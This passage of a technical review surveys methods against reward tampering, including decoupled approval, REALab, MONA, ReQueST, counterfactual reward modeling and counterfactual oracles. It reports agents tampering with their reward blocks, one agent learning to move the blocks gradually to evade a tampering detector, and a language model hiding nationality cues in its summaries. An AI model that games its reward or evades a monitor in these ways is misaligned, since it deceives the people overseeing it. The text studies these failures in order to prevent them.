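In the same example, suppose a bonus applies to every query, and the policy tampers 90% of the time during one half of training and 10% during the other. The agent draws its queries from the same policy, so it asks most of its questions about tampering in the half when it tampers often and all the scores are high.

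| | Average score for work | Average score for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Half with 90% tampering | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Half with 10% tampering | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Both halves, every answer counts equally | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Both halves, with the correction | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Work is ahead by 1 in each half but behind by 2.2 overall, an instance of Simpson's paradox. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this, as it does with random draws, and puts work ahead by 1 again. DA-PG doesn't keep running averages of this kind, so it needs no correction.

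Uesato and colleagues ran a similar two-action example 100 times from random starting estimates, with a bonus of 10. With the correction, DA-QL favored the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 of the runs. Without the correction, it did so in 15 runs, and coupled Q-learning did so in none. They also proved that the corrected version eventually ranks actions by their true approval, again assuming that the corruption is additive and doesn't depend on the query. The proof covers a finite table of states and actions, not a neural network.

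### The REALab experiment

Most simulated environments send the reward to the agent through a channel that it can't touch, so they can't test any of this. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents a 3D platform without such a channel. The platform stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks on the floor, and the agent can pick the blocks up. Moving one block distorts only the next reading, while moving the other distorts every later reading.

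In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each and can then open a door to reach a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the value read from the blocks ever differed from the value written to them by more than 10. The approval scores came from a neural network that had learned the task with secure rewards and gave no penalty for tampering.

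| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Coupled approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Coupled approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
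| Secure rewards, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate of accidental contact, and DA-PG matched it. Most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning, however, came from maximizing approval one step at a time, even without decoupling. An agent that does this gets no credit for walking over to the blocks, so it tampers only when the apples happen to lead it past them. Decoupling then reduced tampering from 18% to 6%, or from 26% to 12% with Q-learning.

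The detector was a network trained to recognize tampering. When it did, it lowered the reward and could end the episode. It had worked well on an agent that wasn't trained against it, but the agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

As evidence for decoupling, the experiment has several limits:

- Each result is an average of only two training runs. Uesato and colleagues report that tampering rates varied by less than 3% between runs for every method except standard reinforcement learning, so the gap between 18% and 6% is probably real.
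- A network gave the approval, and training took roughly 100 million steps. No person could answer that many questions.
- On a second task, both policy-gradient versions tampered in 1% of episodes. The approver there had learned to avoid tampering, which left decoupling little to improve.
- The measurement can't separate deliberate tampering from clumsiness. Kumar and colleagues recommend comparing both corruption and performance with a baseline for this reason.

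The actions in REALab are also small movements. If an action were an instruction such as "reorganize the office", a single action could set off a long sequence of events that included tampering. Maximizing approval one step at a time would then give much less protection, so decoupling would be more useful. The tests in 2020 didn't cover that case, but in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 10 states and 4 actions each, a single action could corrupt the score. DA-PG earned at least 80% of the approver's return in all of them, while the coupled version did so in 35%.

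### Approval without seeing the outcome

Decoupling makes the person's job harder, because scoring an action that the agent didn't take requires predicting what it would have led to.

In *MONA*, overseers score the action the agent actually takes, so the feedback isn't decoupled in Uesato and colleagues' sense. As a safeguard, the overseers must base the score on their own judgment of the action, not on its results. The agent can still gain from a single action that misleads the overseer.

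One of the *MONA* experiments shows why the score must not depend on outcomes, even when another model takes the later steps. A language model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then approves or rejects the loan. In the training data, nationality predicts the right answer perfectly, so using it increases the reward. In one version, a frozen model made the decision after each rewrite, and the outcome served as the approval score. The model in training could not coordinate with itself across steps, but it still learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions followed the hints.

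Approval from foresight also has to be good enough to learn from. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested this in a small gridworld where an agent can block a camera and then score twice. In the data released with *MONA*, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated this way 91.5% of the time, while an agent trained on perfect approval never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with classifiers that predict whether an action belongs to intended or cheating behavior. In the best run, the agent did not cheat, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

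That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that has learned so little may not have learned to cheat either, so the zero is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath also attributes the poor performance to too little training.

### Asking about imagined behavior

A system can avoid corrupted answers more thoroughly if it asks about behavior that nobody has carried out and finishes asking before the agent acts. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, call their version ReQueST, for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization. It has four stages:

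1. Random exploration, with no reward, provides data for a model of the environment.
2. The system uses this model to invent sequences of behavior.
3. A person labels each step of a sequence as good, neutral or unsafe, and a group of neural networks learns to predict the labels. The system then returns to stage 2 until the person is satisfied.
4. An agent plans its actions using the environment model and the learned rewards.

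For stage 2, the system searches for the sequence $\tau$ that maximizes

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is how likely the sequence is under the environment model, $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts, and $J$ is an acquisition function. ReQueST uses four of these in turn, each of which produces its own questions:

- Disagreement among the networks finds behavior that the reward model is unsure about.
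- High predicted reward finds behavior that the reward model may be overrating.
- Low predicted reward finds behavior that may be unsafe, which ordinary data seldom include.
- Distance from earlier questions finds behavior unlike anything the person has labeled.

A strictly separated selector can't ask about the policy's current behavior. ReQueST can instead ask about behavior with high predicted reward, which is what an optimizer would pursue under the current reward model, before there is a policy to observe. If the reward model has a flaw that the agent would later exploit, searching for such behavior may reveal it first, and the person can correct it.

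In a simple navigation task, the training examples showed an agent moving up and to the right toward a goal. The reward model assigned even higher reward to going farther in that direction, and the first high-reward questions were about the far corner. The simulated user labeled the corner neutral, which removed the error.

The test version of that task started the agent in the far corner, with a trap between it and the goal. ReQueST had already collected feedback on the trap, so its reward model recognized every unsafe state and the agent never entered one. The comparison methods could collect feedback only on places they had visited during training. They therefore had none on the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST also did better in a car-racing game and at recognizing handwritten digits missing from the ordinary training environment.

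Reddy and colleagues designed the navigation and digit tests so that training and deployment would differ sharply. When they tested the same reward models under training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse. Real behavior is a better source of questions if the agent will keep facing the same situations.

The best amount of realism also varied. In the navigation task, the system had to ignore realism altogether to find the trap. In the racing game, it did best when every sequence was possible under the environment model, since people would struggle to judge a car that moves in impossible ways. The users in these tests were all programs that knew the true reward, so the tests don't show how well people cope with strange questions.

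### ReQueST with real people

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with paid contractors in a 3D world where an agent collects apples. Twenty people spent a total of 160 hours exploring the world by hand to supply data for the environment model. The feedback on imagined behavior took only 10 more hours. The contractors watched short generated clips and drew a curve for each showing how good every moment was. They drew 500 curves for random behavior, then 200 for behavior that the reward model rated especially high or low.

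In one set of environments, the agent could fall off the edge. ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and all of its falls before deployment were mistakes contractors made while exploring. The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. The standard agent learned to eat all three, but it fell more than 900 times in training even in the best case.

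Another set of environments used the blocks from REALab. The standard agent pushed them apart to fix its reward at a high value and barely collected any apples. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task. But it took its rewards from the learned model rather than the blocks, so it had nothing to gain by moving them. The contractors also had instructions to mark being close to a block as bad. The REALab experiment was a harder test in this respect, because its agents depended on the blocks and its approver didn't object to tampering.

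Rahtz and colleagues also supplemented people's judgments of the clips with a hand-written rule. The curves rewarded being near an apple, which would have taught the agent to stand beside one forever. The rule therefore gave a large bonus when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it does when the agent eats an apple. With simple labels like those in the original ReQueST, the agent had trouble eating even one apple consistently. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had very few examples to learn from.

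The method depends on people recognizing danger in a clip, preferably before any harm occurs. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where a safe state is very close to one in which the cup breaks. They also warn that future systems may find forms of tampering that people can't recognize.

ReQueST can meet all four conditions for separation if it finishes asking questions before the agent acts and nothing the agent does affects the environment model. The agent's policy doesn't affect that model when the data comes from random exploration or human explorers. For environments too complex to learn this way, Reddy and colleagues suggest adding data from an agent as it trains. That agent's choices would then determine which parts of the world the model describes well, and so which behaviors the system can ask people about.

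## Asking what people would have said under a default policy

A learner can also work out what people would have said if the agent had followed a fixed policy, called the default policy, and base the reward function on those hypothetical answers. The agent's real actions may still distort what people tell it, but they can't change what people would have said under the default policy.

### The reward in the envelope

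Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with three instructions for a new agent. Each instruction is to maximize a reward function written in an envelope, but they differ in which one counts:

- If it is the reward function that someone wrote an hour ago, the agent can't change it, so the learning process is uninfluenceable.
- If it is whatever will be in the envelope an hour from now, the process is riggable, because the agent can write its own reward function and put it there.
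- If it is what would have been in the envelope an hour from now had nobody turned the agent on, the process is uninfluenceable again. The agent can still write a message, but that message isn't evidence about what people would have written without it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related proposal in 2014. People would write down their values and hide them in an envelope, and the AI system would try to work out what they had written and act on its best guess. Everitt and Hutter note that this would give the system a reason to use any available evidence about human values.

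### Why the agent's actions drop out

The third instruction works for any learning process $\rho$. Let $\pi_0$ be the default policy. For each environment $\mu$, imagine running the default policy there, and see which reward functions the original process would return:

$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

The agent's own policy doesn't appear in this formula, so $\eta_{\pi_0}$ is the kind of distribution an uninfluenceable process needs. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it combines $\eta_{\pi_0}$ with its beliefs about the environment, which it updates using its real history. Its actions affect the result only through the evidence they produce, and it can't plan to move its beliefs in a particular direction.

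Suppose the default for the child choosing a career is to ask the mother. The worlds BB and BD then lead to the banker reward function, and DB and DD lead to the doctor reward function. A child who knows that the world is BD can go into banking without asking anyone. Asking the father is useful only if his opinion helps predict hers. If each career is equally likely and the parents agree 80% of the time, hearing "doctor" from the father makes the doctor reward function 80% likely. If their opinions are independent, his answer leaves the probability at 50%.

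The result also depends on what the designers count as part of the environment. Suppose the chess agent can swap its two reward functions before a coin toss decides its side, and the default is not to swap. If the designers treat the way the coin will land as a fixed fact about the environment, an agent that gets heads plays white and is rewarded for white's victory, whether or not it swapped. If they instead model the toss as random within a single environment, the formula averages over heads and tails, and the reward is $\tfrac12 R_W + \tfrac12(1 - R_W) = \tfrac12$ whoever wins. The agent still can't rig anything, but it also has no reason to play well.

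### Counterfactual reward modeling

In the 2019 version of their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and Hutter turn this idea into an algorithm called counterfactual reward modeling. Its default is a "safe policy", which the designers might train in a sealed-off simulation to a reasonable but less than human level of skill. The agent also needs a model of the world that can answer what-if questions, and a simple reward model that takes feedback at face value. To choose an action, it goes through these steps for every policy it might follow:

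1. It uses the world model to predict the states and feedback that the policy would lead to.
2. From these and the real record so far, it infers what the user wants.
3. It predicts the feedback that this user would have given if the agent had followed the safe policy from the beginning.
4. It passes this hypothetical feedback to the reward model, which returns a reward function.
5. It uses that reward function to score the states from step 1.

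The agent then takes the next action of the policy with the highest score.

In the gridworld with the expert and the fool, the safe policy stays in the left half of the map, where it can meet only the expert. The agent may explore everywhere and hear from both, but it scores every plan with the expert's feedback, so it gains nothing by getting the fool to approve of rocks.

Everitt and Hutter draw this as a twin network, a diagram with a real and a hypothetical copy of most variables. The score depends on the real states and the hypothetical feedback. Real feedback can affect the score only by informing the agent's later decisions, so the agent has a reason to make the feedback more informative but no reason to bias it. The questions that determine the agent's reward are the ones the safe policy would have asked, so the agent could choose its own questions, which strict separation forbids.

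The main alternative is to infer people's preferences directly with Bayes' rule and maximize the result. Both methods avoid the incentive to tamper with feedback, but they need different things from the designers:

| | Direct inference | Counterfactual reward modeling |
|---|---|---|
| What determines the reward | What the user really wants | What the user would have said under the safe policy |
| What the answer model must get right | How preferences lead to feedback, even after tampering | Predictions of feedback under the safe policy |
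| How feedback becomes a reward function | Bayes' rule | A simple reward model |
| What else it needs | Starting probabilities for the user's preferences | The same, plus a safe policy and a what-if model |

In direct inference, the designers have to specify the answer model, which describes how feedback depends on the user's true preferences. The agent can't learn this model from data because it never observes those preferences. If the designers treat the expert and the fool as equally credible, the agent may ask both and average their answers.

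The counterfactual agent also infers preferences, in step 2, but only to predict feedback. This protects it from some mistakes. Suppose the model has its labels reversed, so it labels people who want diamonds "rock lovers", but still predicts correctly what they will say. An agent that directly maximizes the inferred preferences will collect rocks, while the counterfactual agent will predict a request for diamonds and collect them.

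Other mistakes still matter, because an agent that has heard only from the fool and wrongly trusts him may also mispredict what the expert would have said. Everitt and Hutter therefore suggest that the agent ignore possible future changes to its reward model and its what-if predictions, so that it has no motive to stop people from correcting them. They expect the computation to be about as demanding as full Bayesian inference.

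### Three failures in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, with the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Money lies directly north of the start and a stethoscope directly south. The banker reward function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor reward function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 per move. The episode ends when the agent reaches either object or walks into a wall.

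The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it visits. If it has asked neither, its reward is an equal mix of the two reward functions. The counterfactual agent's default is to walk east to the mother, so its reward function is always the one she would name. Armstrong and colleagues treat her answer as correct when calculating the true scores. They trained the agents with Q-learning, using 1,000 runs for each set-up.

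| What the agent knows about the parents | Standard agent | Its own expected score | Its true score | Counterfactual agent | Its true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BD for certain | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes the money | 9.9 |
| DD for certain | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four worlds equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | Asks the mother and obeys | 5.0 |
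| BB or DD, equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent spends five moves on a trip that should take one, because it visits the mother to ask a question whose answer it already knows. This sacrifices reward with certainty, since going straight to the money would score higher under both reward functions.

In the second row, the agent does not ask. Any answer would be "doctor", which would limit its reward to 1. Without an answer, half of its reward still comes from the banker function, so the money is worth 5 to it. It takes the money and expects 4.9, but by the mother's standard the money is worth nothing and the move was wasted.

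The third row is the unriggable but influenceable case. The standard agent asks the father because he is closer. When the parents agree, which happens half the time, it averages 5.2. When they disagree, it collects the wrong object and gets −0.3, so its overall average is 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip because only the mother's answer is relevant.

In the last row, either parent's answer will do, so both agents take the shorter trip.

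The experiment shows the failures clearly, but the counterfactual agent's better true scores depend largely on whose opinion is treated as correct. If the father's opinion were correct, the standard agent would get 5.2 in the third row and the counterfactual agent only 2.25.

The construction also does not guarantee that an agent will ask. In the third row, asking first would be worth 5.0 to the counterfactual agent, and going straight for the money would be worth 4.9. If the mother were one square farther away, asking would be worth only 4.8, and the agent would guess.

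### Choosing the default

The simplest default is to do nothing, as if nobody had turned the agent on. But an agent that does nothing asks no questions, so in the gridworld the original rule would return the even mixture in every world, and the agent would always take the money. In the world DD, it would get the same −0.1 as the agent that refused to ask. The envelope has a similar weakness, because if people had tried to turn the agent on and failed, they might have spent the hour looking for the fault instead of writing down a reward function.

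A default policy that only tries to learn would ask much better questions, because it has no task to make easier and so gains nothing from one answer over another. But like a selector that plans ahead, it might push people into firm views because these are easier to learn. Nobody would actually be pressured, since the default is hypothetical, but the agent would still adopt the reward function that people would have given after being pressured.

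A safe default policy is a compromise between these two. It asks questions but is not skilled enough to manipulate anyone. Its questions can still be poor, and the construction preserves whatever the default would have produced, including its mistakes. If the default policy would have met only the fool, the agent will pursue the fool's opinions regardless of what it learns from the expert.

Another difficulty is that people comment on what they see. A safe policy never tries the unusual things a more capable agent might do, so the hypothetical feedback contains no objections to them. If the user objects to one of these actions in reality, the objection counts only as evidence about what they would have said about the safe policy's behavior. The reward model has to generalize from feedback on that behavior to the unusual actions.

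Designers also have to decide when the default begins. Everitt and Hutter start it at the beginning of the episode. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, whose method ignores any benefit that comes from influencing a protected part of the world, restart it at each decision. They describe three ways to estimate how the protected part would otherwise develop:

- Simulate a trusted policy from the present situation.
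- Use a rule for how the protected part tends to change by itself.
- Assume that it stays as it is now.

They consider simulating a trusted policy the most principled option. In their recommender simulation, it slowed the drift in users' preferences only slightly more than the other two did, and each added less than 15% to training time.

Another of their examples shows what restarting does. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path. The long path earns 1, and the short path earns 10 once the person is out of the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent that scores its plans as if the person will stay where they are takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, this second agent treats their new position as the starting point and takes the short path.

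In reward learning, if the default restarts, an agent that accidentally changes someone's mind will then follow the changed opinion. With a default that runs from the beginning, the agent would follow the original opinion, even if the person now sincerely disagrees with it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) suggests that this choice may have no straightforward solution. It compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change and finds that each one either tends to permit unwanted influence or is too averse to risk.

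Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point out that, beyond a single time step, experimental data can't determine the effects their method needs without further assumptions. In the career example, suppose that each child can ask only one parent, and that tests on many children show each parent saying "banker" half the time. This result is consistent with parents who always agree, always disagree or answer independently. A child who has to do what the mother would have said should copy the father's answer in the first case, reverse it in the second and ignore it in the third. The tests can't distinguish these cases. The designers of a simulation can, because they know how it generates both answers.

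### Training on hidden answers

If the hypothetical situation is simple enough, designers can sometimes make it happen. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) do this for an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. An ordinary oracle gains by giving self-fulfilling answers. For example, in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) describe a trusted system that predicts that a company's stock will soon be worthless. The prediction bankrupts the company, and the system gets the highest possible score for accuracy.

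Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. After it answers, a random draw decides what happens:

- Usually, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. People then read the answer.
- Occasionally, an "erasure" occurs. People never see the answer. An automatic system waits for the real outcome, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

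Let $F$ be the quantity in question, $o$ the oracle's answer, and $I_E$ a variable that is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is $I_E\,S(F, o)$, where $S$ is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest expected score for reporting the true expected value. One such rule is $-(F-o)^2$. The oracle's expected reward is then

$$P(E)\;\mathbb{E}\big[-(F-o)^2 \mid E\big] = -P(E)\Big[\operatorname{Var}(F \mid E) + \big(\mathbb{E}[F \mid E] - o\big)^2\Big]$$

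Nobody reads the answer during an erasure, so $o$ has no effect on $F$ in those episodes. The oracle can improve only the last term, and its best answer is $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the expected value of $F$ if nobody reads the answer. The probability of an erasure only multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't change the best answer, but rarer erasures give the oracle fewer episodes to learn from.

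Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published prediction, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. When people read the prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. For example, if a company would have made 6 and people read a prediction of 6, it made 7.8.

The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones, as the design intends. An oracle that learned from published predictions could reach zero error by predicting 10.5 for the same company, because publishing that prediction produces a profit of exactly 10.5. The counterfactual oracle is less accurate about what happens after a prediction is published, but it doesn't factor in the effects of its own predictions. This can be useful to someone who asks about future dangers, because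 they want to know what will happen without a warning so that the warning can prevent it.

The design fails if people respond to an erasure by asking the question again, because the first oracle's prediction can then account for the effect of a second oracle's answer. In the company example, if people keep asking identical oracles until they get an answer they can read, every oracle should predict 10.5, which is again a self-fulfilling prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking the same question again after an erasure. The rule is hard to enforce across separate organizations. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points out that if several groups run their own oracles with separate random draws, people can still read the others' predictions when one is hidden.

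The same method can train a system to predict answers about the reward. Let $F$ be what a person would say if asked which of two behaviors is better. The system commits to a prediction before a random draw determines whether to ask the person, who never sees the prediction. If the system can't predict the draw, the cases with real answers are a fair sample of all the cases. The predictions can then be used in place of answers in the remaining cases.

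This covers simple defaults in which people don't see the system's output. To collect real examples of what people would say after a year under some other policy, designers would have to run that policy for a year. The outcome also has to be measurable. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment during an erasure.

### Erasing answers only in the model

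*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a system that shows people every answer it gives. The system learns one model of the world from real events and uses it to build a second, a planning model in which people always see a blank screen. It then picks the answer that would be most accurate in the planning model and displays it in the real world.

No answers are lost, but the system has to predict how people react to a blank screen without having seen them do so. In the company example, all of its data would come from published predictions. It could learn that each extra point of predicted profit adds 0.6 to the real profit. If it treated a blank screen as a prediction of zero, it would expect a profit of 4.2 from the company that would really make 6.

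Holtman suggests adding some real erasures as a form of exploration, but then people would again sometimes see a blank screen instead of an answer. Another suggestion is to learn from times when people asked about something else. On a day when they read about one company, they get no prediction about the others, so the others' profits show what happens without a prediction. This works only if the answer about one company doesn't affect the rest. If it leads investors to sell shares in one company to buy another, the data will be misleading. Another remaining problem is that people in the planning model may consult a second oracle when they see the blank screen.

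### Correcting the average instead

Armstrong and colleagues also describe an algebraic way to make a process unriggable. It adds a correction to the learned reward function after each action, so that every action leads to the same average reward function as the default. When the agent takes only one action $a$ and gets one observation $o$, the correction is

$$T(a) = e_0 - \sum_o P(o \mid a, \xi)\, e_\rho(ao)$$

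where $e_0$ is the expected reward function under the default, and $e_\rho(ao)$ is the one that the original process returns after $a$ and $o$.

Put in terms of careers, their example has a mother who is certain to say "banker" and a father who is equally likely to say either. The default is to ask the mother, so $e_0 = R_B$. Asking the father would give $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ on average, so the correction for asking him is $\tfrac12 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$:

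| Father's answer | Original reward function | Corrected reward function |
|---|---|---|
| "Banker" | $R_B$ | $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$ |
| "Doctor" | $R_D$ | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ |

The corrected functions average to $R_B$, as intended. But the one for "banker" isn't a mixture of the two original goals, because it gives the doctor reward function a negative weight. If $R_D$ counted the patients that the child cured, the child would lose reward for curing them, although neither parent wanted this. Similar reward functions appeared in the proof that relates unriggable processes to uninfluenceable ones, but only to show that two processes were equivalent, whereas here the agent would act on them. The counterfactual construction with the same default returns $R_B$, whatever the father says.

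The correction also does nothing to stop the chess agent, because its process is already unriggable and the correction is therefore zero.

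## How much information each design gives up

Preventing the policy from influencing which questions are asked can reduce how much the learner finds out. A design loses information if it chooses questions without considering earlier answers or what the policy needs to know, or if it discards answers and outcomes it could have learned from. Separation itself causes only some of this loss.

### Searching for a threshold

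Suppose a robot has to learn how fast its user wants it to move, on a scale from 0 to 1. It can ask whether any particular speed is too fast, and the user always answers correctly. An adaptive selector asks about 0.5 first. If that is too fast, it asks about 0.25, and otherwise about 0.75. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers narrow it to a width of 1/1024.

A list written in advance has to cover every possibility. With $n$ questions it splits the scale into $n+1$ pieces, and the answers show only which piece contains the preferred speed. If no piece may be wider than 1/1024, the list needs 1,023 questions. Their answers give 10 bits in total, or about 0.01 bits each, while the adaptive selector gets the same 10 bits from ten questions. Random questions do worse because they leave uneven gaps. If the preferred speed is equally likely to be anywhere, the piece containing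 it has an average width of $2/(n+2)$, so it takes 2,046 random questions to bring the average down to 1/1024.

A fixed acquisition rule keeps the full advantage of adapting questions to earlier answers. The question with the highest information gain is the one the user is equally likely to answer either way. When all speeds are equally likely, that is the question about a speed of 0.5. After each answer, the same formula picks the middle of the remaining range. The policy doesn't affect these choices. The factor of 100 therefore comes from committing to the questions in advance, which separation doesn't require.

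Revising the list once avoids most of that loss. A first list of 31 evenly spaced questions narrows the range to 1/32, and another 31 within that range narrow it to 1/1024, for 62 questions in total. Five lists of three questions each would reach the same range with only 15. Asking questions in lists suits designers who want many people to answer at the same time, or who want to check each list before anyone sees it.

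### What noise does to the gap

Suppose the user now gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever the speed. Each answer then carries at most 0.53 bits. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) describes the natural target for an adaptive search as the number of bits to be found divided by the number each answer can carry. Here that is 10/0.53, or about 19 questions.

*On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows that errors of this kind lengthen a fixed list of questions by a similar factor to an adaptive sequence, so they don't narrow the gap between the two. Requiring more certainty can widen the gap, because it adds questions to the adaptive total but multiplies the length of the fixed list.

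Real people tend to make more mistakes when two options are close, and that does narrow the gap. An adaptive selector soon asks only about speeds near the preferred one, where the user is least sure. Suppose the user calls speed $x$ too fast with probability $p = \sigma(\beta(x-t))$, where $t$ is the preferred speed and $\beta$ measures how sharply the user can tell speeds apart. If the learner knows $\beta$, the standard measure of how much an answer reveals about $t$ (its Fisher information) is

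$$\beta^2\, p(1-p)$$

This is highest at $t$ itself, where it equals $\beta^2/4$. Over a list spread evenly along the scale, it averages about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large. In the long run, the list therefore needs about $\beta/4$ times as many answers for the same precision. With a preferred speed of 0.5, the figures are:

| $\beta$ | How often the user is right about a speed 0.1 away | Answers the even list needs, relative to adaptive questions |
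|---|---|---|
| 400 | Almost always | 100 times as many |
| 40 | 98% | 10 times as many |
| 4 | 60% | 1.3 times as many |

There is little reason to adapt if the user can hardly tell the speeds apart.

A learner that doesn't know the shape of the curve loses more, because it can make little use of answers far from the threshold. *An Analysis of Active Learning With Uniform Feature Noise* (2015) gives the error rates that Castro and Nowak found for this case. After $n$ answers, the error is about $n^{-1/(2k-1)}$ if the learner doesn't adapt its questions and $n^{-1/(2k-2)}$ if it does, where a larger $k$ means that answers change more gradually near the threshold. A logistic curve has $k = 2$. With constants left out, a million answers give an error of 0.01 without adapting and 0.001 with adapting. At $k = 10$, the errors would be 0.48 and 0.46.

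The guarantee is weaker still if the designers know only how often people are wrong, not which questions they get wrong. *Activized Learning* (2011) cites a proof by Kääriäinen that the guaranteed saving from adaptive questions is then at most a constant factor.

### Answers that change no decision

A selector that adapts well can still waste questions if it uses information gain, which ignores payoffs. The alternative is the expected value of information, which measures how much better the agent expects to do if it hears the answer before it acts:

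$$\text{VOI}(Q) = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[R(\pi) \mid q, Q\big]\Big] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[R(\pi)\big]$$

Here $R(\pi)$ is the total reward of policy $\pi$ under the true reward function, which the agent doesn't know. By this measure, a question has no value if every possible answer would leave the agent with the same best policy. Christiano and colleagues called the measure ideal but used disagreement between reward models instead.

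Suppose banking and medicine are equally likely to be the right career for the child, and the father names the right one 90% of the time. Asking him gives the child 0.53 bits of information about which career is right. The wrong career scores 0 points. If banking scores 10 points when it is right and medicine scores 1, a child who hears "medicine" expects $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ point from banking and 0.9 from medicine. The child therefore chooses banking whatever the father says, and asking doesn't raise its expected score. If banking scores 5 instead, the child does better to follow his advice, and asking raises its expected score from 2.5 to 2.7.

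The choice of questions therefore depends on rewards again. Changing the payoff of banking changes which questions are worth asking, even though nobody's knowledge has changed. The designers also have to decide how a point under the banker reward function compares with a point under the doctor reward function, because the formula adds them together.

This alone doesn't give the selector a reason to prefer one answer over another. If the child treats answers as evidence about a fixed fact, and knows that its mother always says "banker", asking her has no value, however high the reward for banking. But if the child adopts whatever it hears as its goal, the first term of the formula is its expected score after asking, which is what led it to manipulate the choice of parent.

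A wrong answer model can have a similar effect. Suppose banking pays 10 and the mother always says "banker", but the child believes she is right 90% of the time. After asking her, the child always expects a score of 9. After asking the father, it expects 9 or 1, for an average of 5. A selector that calculates the value of information from the child's beliefs won't predict this, because under those beliefs the mother might say "doctor". But a selector trained on the child's expected score will learn to ask her. The child's true average is 5 in both cases, so her answers only make it overconfident.

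A selector can use the value of information and stay separate from reward optimization if it plans with its own model and ignores how well the running policy is doing. This takes much more computation than calculating information gain, because the selector has to find the best behavior after every possible answer to every candidate question.

### Exploring without a reward

Exploration has a similar problem. An agent that explores before anyone has answered a question doesn't know which parts of the environment will matter, so it has to learn about every part.

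Theorists have worked out how much this costs in the worst case. Take an environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, where the final policy may fall short of the best one by at most $\epsilon$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds that Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, compare are:

| What the exploration has to prepare for | Episodes needed for small $\epsilon$ |
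|---|---|
| Any reward function at all | $S^2AH^3/\epsilon^2$ |
| One reward function, or a fairly small set of candidates | $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ |

Ridel and Cohen prove that no algorithm can do substantially better than the first bound. With 100 states, being ready for any reward therefore takes 100 times as many episodes. This is because an agent with a known reward only has to estimate how much reward will follow each action, while an agent preparing for any reward has to estimate the probability of each of the $S$ states that might come next.

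The full saving applies only at very high precision. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm for a small set of candidates also needs about $S^2AH^4/\epsilon$ episodes, which is the larger number unless $\epsilon$ is below $1/(SH)$. With 100 states and 10 steps, the shortfall $\epsilon$ must be less than 0.001, when the total reward can be as high as 10. With the same states and steps and 4 actions, an earlier algorithm reached its best rate only when $\epsilon$ was below about $2 \times 10^{-11}$.

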